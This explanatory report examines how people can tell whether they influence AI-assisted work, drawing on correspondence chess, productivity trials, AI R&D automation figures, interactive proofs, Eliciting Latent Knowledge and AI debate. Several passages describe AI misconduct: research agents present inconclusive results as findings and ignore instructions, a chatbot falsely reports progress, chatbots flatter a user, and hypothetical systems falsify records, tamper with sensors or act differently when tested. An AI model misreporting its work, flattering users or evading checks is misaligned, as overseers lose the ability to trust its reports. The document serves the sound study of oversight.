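People can influence these games by choosing the engine, adjusting its settings and building the databases it uses. Krakowski and colleagues found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computer science or a similar subject, and only six had an official chess rating, averaging 1,994, just below expert level in American chess. The centaur findings also held for 2005–2008, when strong players still took part, which suggests that the findings don't simply reflect strong players no longer entering.

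All this shows that something about the person mattered, but not what. The researchers tried to explain exactly how people add value in engine tournaments, but couldn't. Part of the answer could be money, because they did not control for the speed of each player's computer. Someone who buys a faster computer does influence her results, but this is probably not the kind of influence she would like to think she has.

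A comparison between people also can't show whether any of them improved on the engine. The best partners may have just played its moves while others overruled it and did worse, like the poor judges in Douer and Meyer's experiment. Draws made up 39% of conventional games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. Centaur games could have had fewer draws than engine games because people found wins the engines would have missed, or because they lost drawn positions. The difference could also come from stronger engines in the engine tournaments, which began only in 2014.

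### Almost every game a draw

Since then, decisive games have almost disappeared from the top of correspondence chess. The table's figures for the first 32 world championship finals come from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA). Those for the 33rd come from Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, written for the International Correspondence Chess Federation.

| World final | Years | Games on record | Draws | Share drawn |
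|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 121 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 93% |

The recent figures overstate how often anyone wins by playing well. In the 32nd final, one man lost 13 of his 16 games, and the other 16 players drew 116 of the 120 games they played among themselves. In the 33rd, all ten wins came because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event, and ten players shared the title. By August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all as draws, according to the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026).

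Draws are expected when both sides make very few mistakes. Engines also draw most of their games against each other, and The Spectator notes that the main engine championship starts games from risky, unbalanced positions to avoid this. But the draws don't prove that the people contribute nothing, because both sides in a correspondence game have a human partner, and equal contributions would cancel out.

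### What a champion thinks he adds

Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd final, thinks he adds a lot. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he denies that he won because he had the best computers and says the new ideas and long-term plans in his recent wins were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He picks openings that lead to fixed pawn structures, where he thinks engines plan less well, and he makes them examine moves that look bad at first.

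Edwards's best example comes from a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards played a bishop move that appears to lose a piece. Engines rated it a mistake even after days of calculation. But when he entered the position from four moves later in the line where White sacrifices the bishop, they calculated that White was winning. Edwards had written a book about this kind of sacrifice. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position soon afterwards and played a different move.

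This is good evidence that Edwards influenced the move, because he could see what his engine would have played without him. The engine's agreement also had some value as evidence, since its evaluation, unlike ChatGPT's praise of Allan Brooks's mathematics, didn't depend on what the user hoped to hear. It's less clear that Edwards changed the result, because an engine playing alone might have beaten Lobanov with a different twelfth move.

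The example shows how a much weaker partner can help a stronger one. Checking an idea can be far easier than finding it, so someone who suggests many ideas can be useful even if most are bad, as long as the engine rejects the bad ones. The suggestions stop helping when the engine already considers everything worth suggesting.

Edwards thinks engines are now close to that point. In a gloomier article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he says games like the one against Lobanov belong to the time before neural-network engines. He adds that one of his two wins in the world final came from a clerical error, presumably his opponent's. He tied on points with three others and won the title on a tiebreak, so a draw in that game would have left him half a point behind them.

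Edwards also attributes the Russian team's poor result in the correspondence olympiad mainly to sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers. If hardware can matter that much to a national team, it may also explain part of Edwards's own success, since he has two servers that evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. Some people believe they could draw with correspondence masters by running Stockfish, a leading free engine, on a laptop, and Edwards challenges them to prove it. But that test would not separate the effect of the master's judgement from the effect of his hardware.

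A proper trial would give both sides the same engine, hardware and time, and give only one side a human partner. None of the results above comes from a trial like that.

### How many games it would take to know

Suppose that a human partner adds 5 Elo points to an engine. Count a win as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The Elo formula then predicts that the partnership will score, on average,

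$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-5/400}} \approx 0.507$$

points per game against the engine alone, or 50.7%. The exact gain over 50% is about 0.0072 points per game. If 90% of games are draws, the partnership would win about 57 games in every 1,000 and lose 43.

Five points is a guess, but a sensible one. In the 32nd final, the players other than the man who lost 13 games drew about 97% of their games. At that draw rate, a player who won every decisive game would score 51.7%, an advantage of only 12 Elo points.

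Detecting a difference of 0.0072 points per game depends on how much scores vary by chance. A draw scores the average of ½, while a win or a loss is ½ away from it. If one game in ten is decisive, the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.16 points per game, or 22 times the difference.

Now suppose that the engine plays *n* games against a fixed opponent of its own strength, and the partnership plays another *n* games against the same opponent. Averaging over more games reduces the noise, and the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

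$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.025}{n}}.$$

The 2 appears because both averages are uncertain. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers call a difference real only if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard deviations, they would miss it about half the time. To catch it 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.80 in total. So *n* has to be large enough for 0.0072 to equal 2.80 standard deviations:

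$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.025 \times 2.80^2}{0.0072^2} \approx 7{,}600.$$

The comparison would take 7,600 games with the human and 7,600 without. About 3,800 games would be enough if the partnership played the engine directly. An engine must average 50% against a copy of itself if each side has White equally often, so nobody would need to measure how the engine scores without the human.

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. In the centaur tournaments, where 54% of games were drawn, detecting a contribution of 50 Elo points would have taken about 350 games in each group. At the same draw rate, a 5-point contribution would take about 35,000 games in each group. Draws make a small effect easier to detect because they make scores less noisy.

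No player could learn from her own results that she adds 5 rating points. In a world final, she plays 16 games over two years or more. Her contribution would be worth about a tenth of a point over those games, while chance typically moves her score by about 0.6 points in either direction. At that pace, she would need roughly a thousand years to play the 7,600 games needed to detect her contribution. Even at 100 games a year, she would need 76 years, and she would have to keep using the same engine long after everybody else had replaced it.

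A federation could pool the games instead, for example by asking 475 players to play 16 each. Each player would then learn how much people like her add on average, but not whether she herself adds more than average or makes the engine worse.

Judging moves takes far fewer games than judging results. A player could write down the engine's choice before making her own, and later have a stronger engine evaluate every position where the two differed. Krakowski and colleagues similarly used Stockfish 10 to grade moves played before anyone had access to it. Edwards found serious mistakes in almost all of his favourite old correspondence games when he analysed them with neural-network engines. But the engine that grades the moves has to be stronger than the human and engine playing together, so people who work with the strongest engine of their day have to wait for its successor. A better move also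 may not change the result of the game.

### Vanished or moved

Human influence on the results of top correspondence chess may have nearly vanished. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a discussion on the computer chess forum TalkChess, Uski (2023) joked that 17 copies of Stockfish were playing. Another member, Uri Blass, said the only win might come from somebody miscopying an engine's move.

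The other reading is that people now influence the games by choosing the engine and the openings and deciding which positions get days of computing time, though they no longer find better moves than the engine by looking at the board. The centaur results up to 2017 and Edwards's game against Lobanov support this reading, but both date from before engines with neural networks became standard. The more recent finals suggest that among the best players these choices now rarely make the difference between a draw and a win.

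Human partners can still turn a draw into a loss. Edwards says that playing his beloved Kan Sicilian as Black would risk defeat, so he avoids it. Any player can lose by choosing a bad opening, copying a move wrongly or resigning, so people still have plenty of influence in the sense this report uses. But a player who wants to know whether she is helping needs to compare her results with those of the engine playing alone, and the engine wouldn't have made those mistakes.

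People may also influence the course of a drawn game without influencing the result. Blass said he would be surprised if the finalists played only Stockfish's first choices, because there are usually several moves that keep the draw. A player who picks among them can shape the whole game and be right to feel that it was partly hers, but she would be wrong to infer that she helped secure the draw.

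Chess players can at least separate these questions, because the goal of the game is fixed, every game has a clear score, and anyone can replay the same position a thousand times. But for the blood-stock manager, whether a weekend went well depends on how she weighs the northern clinics against the southern ones. A count of shortages leaves out much of what she cares about, and she can't replay the holiday with different advice. Most work is more like hers, and programmers have misjudged even whether AI tools made them faster or slower.

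## Programmers and researchers working with AI agents

In early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers worked on real software projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. Afterwards they estimated that the tools had cut their working time by 20%, when the tools had lengthened it by 19%.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports this trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The programmers contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve, and had worked on them for five years on average. They listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each job, whether the programmer could use AI. They completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and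 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before they started, the 16 programmers expected AI to save 24% of their time. After using it, they still estimated a 20% saving, but the measured result was that they took 19% longer with AI. The group was small and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so AI may have slowed them only slightly, but a 20% saving is well outside that range.

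The programmers' estimates of how long a job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long it took, both with and without AI (1 would be a perfect match), so they weren't bad at judging time in general. The 19% even comes from their own records of the hours they worked. But nobody did the same job both ways, so they had to guess how long each job would have taken the other way.

Each programmer did only about 15 jobs, so careful records would not have helped any one of them much. If one programmer's jobs vary about as much as the whole group's, her records would be compatible with anything from a third less time to more than twice as much. She would have the same problem as the chess players, who play too few games to show what they add.

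Screen recordings suggest one reason for the mistake. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output, or idle. Some also said that AI made the work less effortful, and people could easily mistake easier work for faster work. However, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts who had only read about the trial predicted even bigger time savings, of 39% and 38%, so the programmers may just have kept the expectation they started with.

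The trial measured how AI affected the programmers' speed but didn't measure how much the programmers affected the work. The programmers chose the jobs, accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and mostly reported making major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues also tested agents (AI systems that carry out a whole task by themselves) on some of the same projects. In preliminary results, the agents often got the core of a job right but left out documentation or important tests. So the programmers probably made the difference between code that worked and code that a project would accept. A programmer who misjudged how much time AI saved her could still be right that the finished code depended on her.

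### The trial a year later

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Neither result rules out zero time savings, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger than measured, because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it.

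Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for four of her ten equally long jobs and makes no difference to the other six. Overall, AI saves her 20% of her time. If she keeps those four jobs out of the trial, the results will show no time saved.

The second trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Programmers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long a job had taken. One finished none of the jobs for which AI was forbidden. A reanalysis posted online, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a saving of about 20%, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure. METR considers its own data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown.

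A programmer who believed throughout 2025 that AI was saving her 20% of her time would have been wrong in the spring and perhaps right by the end of the year, without noticing any change. Finding out who is right is also getting harder, because the people who are most certain that AI helps them are the least willing to work without it.

METR still asks people for their own estimates. A survey that May (METR, 2026) asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced with it. METR calls such surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Asking about value makes sense, since some programmers in the second trial said they took on different kinds of tasks when they had agents. Someone who does more of the tasks that agents are good at may finish them very quickly without producing much more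 value.

### Who leads the work

Speed is weak evidence of who is in charge, and AI companies have begun to publish figures that seem to address this more directly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human does. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

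The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. Epoch AI presents the list as a first attempt and asks readers to point out missing tasks.

Anthropic's own models made its ratings, which were based on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. If the models overstated AI's role by the same amount in February and August, that wouldn't explain the rise between those months. But the records may have changed too. If agents began posting their own progress reports, for example, the same division of labour could look more AI-led than before.

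Asking the staff might not be better. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report Anthropic published in February 2026, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like Anthropic's.

Even perfect ratings would not record where the high-level prompt came from. Suppose one researcher gives Claude a hypothesis that nobody else had thought of, and Claude does the rest. Another asks Claude what to try next and pastes its answer back in as an instruction. Both tasks would count as AL4, though the first researcher changed what the company studied and the second may have changed nothing. The index would show a difference only at AL5, where, according to Mint, the AI also identifies the problem.

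### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents still need a lot of steering on longer tasks. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. The figure covers about six months, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

The number of times people intervene in an agent's work does not show how much they still matter, because an intervention could be anything from a correction that rescued the task to a prompt to keep going. Comparing the success rates of tasks with and without interventions would not show this either. People presumably step in more often when a task is going badly, so useful interventions could look harmful. A company could learn more by copying an agent's session at the moment someone steps in and letting one copy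 continue without the intervention.

A low rate of interventions, like a low override rate, can mean either that people are satisfied or that they can't tell when something is wrong. At Anthropic, people rarely step in through the company's monitoring system. Raj reports that automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human. According to Business Today, the monitors flag only one or two of every thousand transcripts. But the people who configured the monitors may have a lot of influence over what the agents do, even in a week when nobody intervenes.

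The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review is now the bottleneck for Anthropic's engineers because Claude writes so much of the code. That gives reviewers a reason to read less carefully and step in less often.

### Doing, correcting and choosing

Figures like these conflate how much of the work people do, how often they intervene, and how much they influence what the work is about. OpenAI's research organisation, for example, used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, so people put in about 24% of the working time. If that rose to 99 agent-workdays, the human share would fall to 1%, but people wouldn't necessarily have less say in what the agents studied.

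Suppose Ines runs a laboratory that can study either vaccines or antibiotics. She spends an hour writing instructions, then leaves her agents to do 99 hours of work. If she asks for vaccines, they study vaccines 98% of the time. If she asks for antibiotics, they misunderstand her and study vaccines 3% of the time. Ines does 1% of the work and never intervenes, but her influence over the topic, measured as the difference between those two rates, is 95 percentage points.

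In another laboratory, an AI system plans the research and Jonas does the experiments. He works 99 hours for every hour the system runs, and he corrects its mistakes every day. But the system chooses vaccines as the topic 90% of the time if he asks for vaccines and 88% of the time if he asks for antibiotics, so his influence over the topic is only 2 percentage points.

Jonas may well feel more influential than Ines because he constantly sees his corrections change things. He does affect whether the experiments succeed, but he would be wrong to take this as evidence that he affects the experiments' purpose.

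OpenAI says that its people still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. That is only weak evidence that people are in charge, because choosing a direction doesn't take many words. An agent could write a million words of code and one sentence recommending that the team drop a project, and the sentence could matter more. If Ines picked her topic from a shortlist her agents had written, she would keep the formal authority to choose, but the agents might have much of the real authority.

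### Research with nobody steering

Some direct evidence of what people contribute comes from having agents work without them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and further credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

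After receiving their instructions, the agents did all the work, including the engineering, without human help. The authors clearly rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1. People had still chosen the subject, because the agents worked on the questions they received.

The agents had more trouble carrying out the research than coming up with ideas. They proposed directions that closely resembled those of the original authors, but tested them on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the inconclusive results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, though they finished with hours to spare and less than half the model budget spent.

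Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI tools, and these raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that a person working with such an agent could contribute a lot with very little work, by refusing to accept a weak result and telling the agent to start again.

The experiment can't confirm this, because it had no version in which a researcher steered the agent. The original authors had also spent months on their papers, compared with the agents' six days. These authors knew they were reviewing an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The experiment covered only two papers, although GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had similar problems when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, and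 the results could soon look different.

The agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring, how often to ask for reviews, and how long the paper could be. A reader of the finished paper would notice that it was too long, but would have to check the logs to learn that the agent had cut its exploration short.

### Feeling more capable

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The participants kept diaries and gave interviews between April and June 2025, and the researchers visited them at home and at work. Participants most often said that AI had made them better able to shape their lives as they wished. They described getting tasks done, thinking more clearly, managing their emotions and dealing with other people.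 Fewer felt better able to deal with large institutions and systems.

The researchers could observe how people used chatbots, but they relied on participants' own reports that they had gained agency and that AI was the cause. The study didn't compare participants with similar people who didn't use AI. It also recruited only daily users, so it would have missed anyone who tried a chatbot, found it useless and stopped. Several of the researchers work at Google, which sells such systems. The researchers warn that feeling more capable may not lead to material effects or lasting ability.

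Beacock and colleagues use "agency" to mean a general sense of being able to act in the world, not a feeling of control over the chatbot. Someone could gain a lot of agency in this sense while having little influence over the chatbot's advice.

Failures did little to change people's minds. One participant, a business owner the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It reported several times that it had nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to prepare it herself. She kept using it because she felt that AI had taken her from fulfilling 60% of her potential to more than 80%. She may be right that it helped her more than it hurt her, but she had no way to measure either percentage.

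Some participants had much better evidence than others. Liam needed to fix a door but didn't know the name of one of its parts. ChatGPT recognised the part from a photograph, and he fixed the door. He knew what he had been unable to do before, so he had good grounds for giving ChatGPT some of the credit. Charmaine believed that using AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings had increased her pay and made male colleagues respect her more. That may be true, but people often earn more as they gain experience, and she couldn't see how her career would have gone without AI.

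## What a weaker party can check, and what it cannot

Charmaine couldn't rerun her career without AI, but people can sometimes test a claim about something they cannot see. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says one is red and the other green. He shows her one in each hand, then turns away and tosses a coin. He swaps the balls if it lands heads and otherwise leaves them. He then turns back, and she says whether he swapped them.

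If the colours differ, she will be right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or slightly less than one in a million. So 20 correct answers should convince him, although he still can't see any difference.

The test works because her claim is exact enough that he can predict her answers if it is true. If she had said that one ball was more beautiful, he couldn't have tested it this way. He has to hide the coin and his hands, because seeing either would let her pass even with identical balls. He also has to repeat the test, because a bluffer has a 50% chance of passing each round, regardless of earlier rounds. Repetition didn't provide the same check when Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT for reassurance more than 50 times, because it could have reassured him every time even if his theory was worthless.

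The man learns that his friend can tell the balls apart, which isn't quite what she told him. She might be recognising one by a scratch, and he has to rule that out some other way.

### What interactive proofs establish

Computer scientists call this kind of test an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A prover, who may have unlimited computing power and may lie, tries to convince a verifier, who has little computing power but can toss coins and ask questions. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and any prover must have only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

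A verifier can check a wide range of claims this way. Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that the range includes every question a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Settling such a question directly could take longer than the age of the universe. One example is which side wins a board game with perfect play, if the game can't last too many moves. A verifier who plays the game badly can still catch a prover who names the wrong side.

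The theorem assumes that the claim is mathematically exact, the verifier never makes a mistake when checking, and the prover can't predict the coin tosses. A person working with an AI system often has to check a vague claim, and she makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what happens to the guarantees when the verifier is a fallible human. In the paper's model, she asks the system for details and checks them one at a time, accepting the claim once enough checks have passed and rejecting it as soon as one fails.

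An organiser, for example, might check a conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random and comparing them with fixed records. Suppose there are 200 requirements and she checks 20. If the schedule violates only one, she has a 10% chance of finding the violation. If it violates 20, her chance of finding at least one is about 89%. Random checks are therefore much better at catching widespread errors than a single important one. Shamir's proof avoids this problem by translating the claim into algebra, where one false statement forces the prover to make others, so random questions almost always expose a false claim. Nobody knows how to do this for the claim that a delivery plan is good.

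Her own mistakes also limit how many useful checks she can make. If she wrongly fails 2% of correct details, a true claim has a 67% chance of passing 20 checks. Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can still be more reliable than one large check if each small check is easy enough. But they have to assume how often people make mistakes, and their simulations used language models in place of people. They also cite an experiment in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges disagreed a lot about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

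### A coin toss to test one's own influence

The same design can test whether a person's instructions make a difference. Suppose that before each of 20 ordinary weekends, the blood-stock manager writes two instructions, one putting the northern clinics first and the other the southern clinics. A colleague tosses a coin to decide which one to send to the system. After each weekend, a judge who doesn't know how the coin landed guesses from the delivery records which instruction the system received.

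If the instructions make no difference to the deliveries, the judge can only guess. The probability of at least 15 correct guesses out of 20 is then

$$\frac{15{,}504 + 4{,}845 + 1{,}140 + 190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} \approx 2\%,$$

where the numbers on top count the ways of getting exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right.

The judge's accuracy also gives a minimum for the size of her influence. Say he guesses "north" with probability *a* when the instruction was north and with probability *b* when it was south. On average he is right with probability

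$$\frac{a + (1 - b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}.$$

The difference *a* − *b* is the instruction's influence on his guess. If he is right 75% of the time in the long run, that influence is 50 percentage points. Since he sees only the records, the instruction must have changed the records at least that much.

A manager with 50 points of influence would have a 62% chance of passing the test (15 or more correct guesses), compared with 2% for a manager with no influence. Passing has a likelihood ratio of about 30, so it would raise a 50% belief that she had that much influence to 97%. This is far better evidence than the feeling of influence, which had a ratio of 1.125 in the made-up example at the start. Failing would lower the same belief only to 28%, because 20 trials often miss a real effect. Her influence on whether a northern clinic runs short is only 2 points. If the judge looked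 only at that outcome, he would be right 51% of the time, and she, like the chess players, would need thousands of trials to detect her influence.

The coin removes a far more capable system's advantage in predicting what people will ask for, because intelligence doesn't help predict a fair coin. So if the deliveries follow the coin, they must depend on the instruction.

The judge must see only the deliveries. If he could also read the system's reply, a line thanking the manager for thinking of the north would let him guess correctly every time. The test would then measure her influence over the reply, and Brooks would easily have passed it.

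The main drawback is that the manager sends an instruction she disagrees with about half the time, which could be dangerous when clinics need blood. She could restrict the test to pairs of instructions she considers equally good, but then she would learn only about her influence over choices she doesn't care about, and the system might be more willing to follow her on those.

### Where the coin toss fails

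She can learn little from the test about something that happens only once. If the system is about to decide whether to close the northern blood bank, she can send one instruction, and the judge has a 50% chance of guessing it even if it made no difference. If she pooled the closure with other decisions, she would learn only her average influence. Whoever runs the system could do better by making 20 copies, giving each one an instruction chosen by coin toss, and comparing the plans before carrying out any of them. That would test her influence over the plan, though not over what happens afterwards, and she would need the operator's cooperation.

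The test can also miss effects that the judge cannot perceive. If the instruction completely changes which donors' blood goes where, but the records look the same to him, he will be right half the time even though her influence is as large as it could be. The colour-blind man solved this problem by relying on his friend's sight. Similarly, the manager could have a second AI system examine the records and guess. She wouldn't need to understand how it guessed, because she could check its guesses against the coin flips. But she would have to be sure that it never saw the instruction and that the first system had left no signal for it.

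Even 20 correct guesses wouldn't show her what her instruction had changed. It might have altered only the order of the rows in a spreadsheet. She can guard against this by deciding beforehand what matters and showing the judge only that, for example the number of units of blood each clinic received. This works for anything she can name and measure. But if she cares whether the hospitals will still be able to cope in ten years, she can't wait for 20 results, and the number of units may be a poor substitute.

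A system may behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it. The test also covers only the two instructions she wrote, so it wouldn't reveal a system that follows both but would overrule a third.

### The camera in the vault

All these tests assume that the records are accurate. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses what to do when the records might be wrong.

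Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show if the system carries out a given plan. People pick the plan with the best predicted footage. But the footage would look just as good if somebody took the diamond and tampered with the camera so that it kept showing a diamond. To predict that footage correctly, the model may have to represent the tampering internally, but people see only a diamond. The researchers ask how to train a model to report the information it has about events off camera.

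People can ask the model whether the diamond is still there and reward correct answers, but only when they can check those answers. In those cases, a model that reports what happened earns the same reward as one that reports what people would believe after watching the footage. The two models give different answers only when the footage misleads people, which is when people most need the truth and can't tell which answer to reward.

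ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, published soon afterwards, called the problem unsolved in the worst case. For every training method ARC had thought of, it could describe a model that would give clearly bad answers despite having the information to give better ones. ARC added that such cases might or might not arise in practice, so its failure to find a guarantee is not evidence that real models behave this way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* restates the task as distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay. The model predicts the same appearance in both cases, so telling them apart would require looking at how it arrives at that prediction.

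The blood-stock manager has the same problem if the system writes the delivery records. It could report that it had done what she asked while delivering the blood as it had already planned. The judge would guess the instruction correctly 20 times out of 20, and the manager would wrongly conclude that she had influenced the deliveries, when she had influenced only the records.

She could telephone the clinics. Suppose the system misreported deliveries to 5 of 50 clinics. If she called 10 at random, she would have a 69% chance of reaching at least one of the 5. She would need to choose the clinics in a way the system can't predict, and the staff would need to count the blood themselves rather than read the same record back to her.

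A similar idea for the vault is to use many sensors of different kinds, so that fooling all of them would be harder than protecting the diamond. One version puts a tag containing a secret code on the diamond. A laser keeps sending the tag random challenges that it can answer only with the code, so replaying old footage would give wrong answers. This is an interactive proof that whoever answers has the code, but not that the diamond is there, because a thief might remove the tag and leave it in the vault.

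### Judging experts from the outside

Calling the clinics doesn't help a person judge whether the plan was wise, since the clinics may not know either. The person then has to decide how far to trust the system, much as a patient decides which of two doctors to believe.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in a 2001 article, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by people who can judge expertise (including formal qualifications), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

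Goldman knew that a novice often can't follow an expert's reasons. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other avoids them. This is some evidence of who knows more, but it may only show who is better at arguing. A far more capable system could presumably answer any objection fluently, whether or not it was right.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they don't think independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers would agree with him whether or not he was right, so even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his word. Agreement among a thousand copies of one AI system is at least as uninformative, and even systems from different companies may share training data and tendencies. Claude and Gemini both continued the praise when reporters gave them excerpts from Brooks's conversation.

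Checking a system's qualifications requires a competent examiner. The examiner can test the system on questions with known answers, but if the system is far more capable than any human, the examiner may have to be another AI system. Interests are easier to check, because even a novice who understands nothing about how the system works can know that a company earns money when its users are satisfied. That gives her a reason to discount the system's compliments, but not to conclude that any particular one is false.

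Goldman thought track records were especially promising, because anybody may later be able to assess a claim that only experts can assess today. A novice who can't check an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse can still see whether it happens when predicted. People could trust chess engines in the same way before understanding their moves. Track records are less useful for a claim such as "your advice improved the plan", which nobody can check later without rerunning the decision.

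### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

A novice might learn more if the experts attack each other's arguments. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a system argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

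Most experiments compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the AI debaters could read and the judges could not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) involved 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, who judged factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 debating both sides. The table shows how often the human judges were right.

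| Subject | One adviser: before | One adviser: after | Debate: before | Debate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories (2024) | 60% | 78% | 60% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Little-known developments (2026) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |

For the stories, "before" means the accuracy of people who answered without help. The other rows compare the same people's first and final answers.

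Judges did better after a debate in all three, but the large result from 2024 came from an unusually helpful setting. The judges couldn't read the full story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Reading these quotations gave the judges part of the debaters' main advantage, which was access to the text, but it would not give them a more capable system's intelligence. According to Carro and colleagues, in earlier experiments where the debaters had no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer directly.

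The 2026 debates had no hidden text either, and their result is weaker than the 16-point rise in accuracy suggests. Carro and colleagues chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, and those in the debate group were initially right only 41.3% of the time. If the debate had just confused them into guessing at random, their accuracy would have risen to 50%. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than that, since the group had only about 90 people. Debate may well have helped them find the truth, but much of the gain could have come from making them doubt false beliefs.

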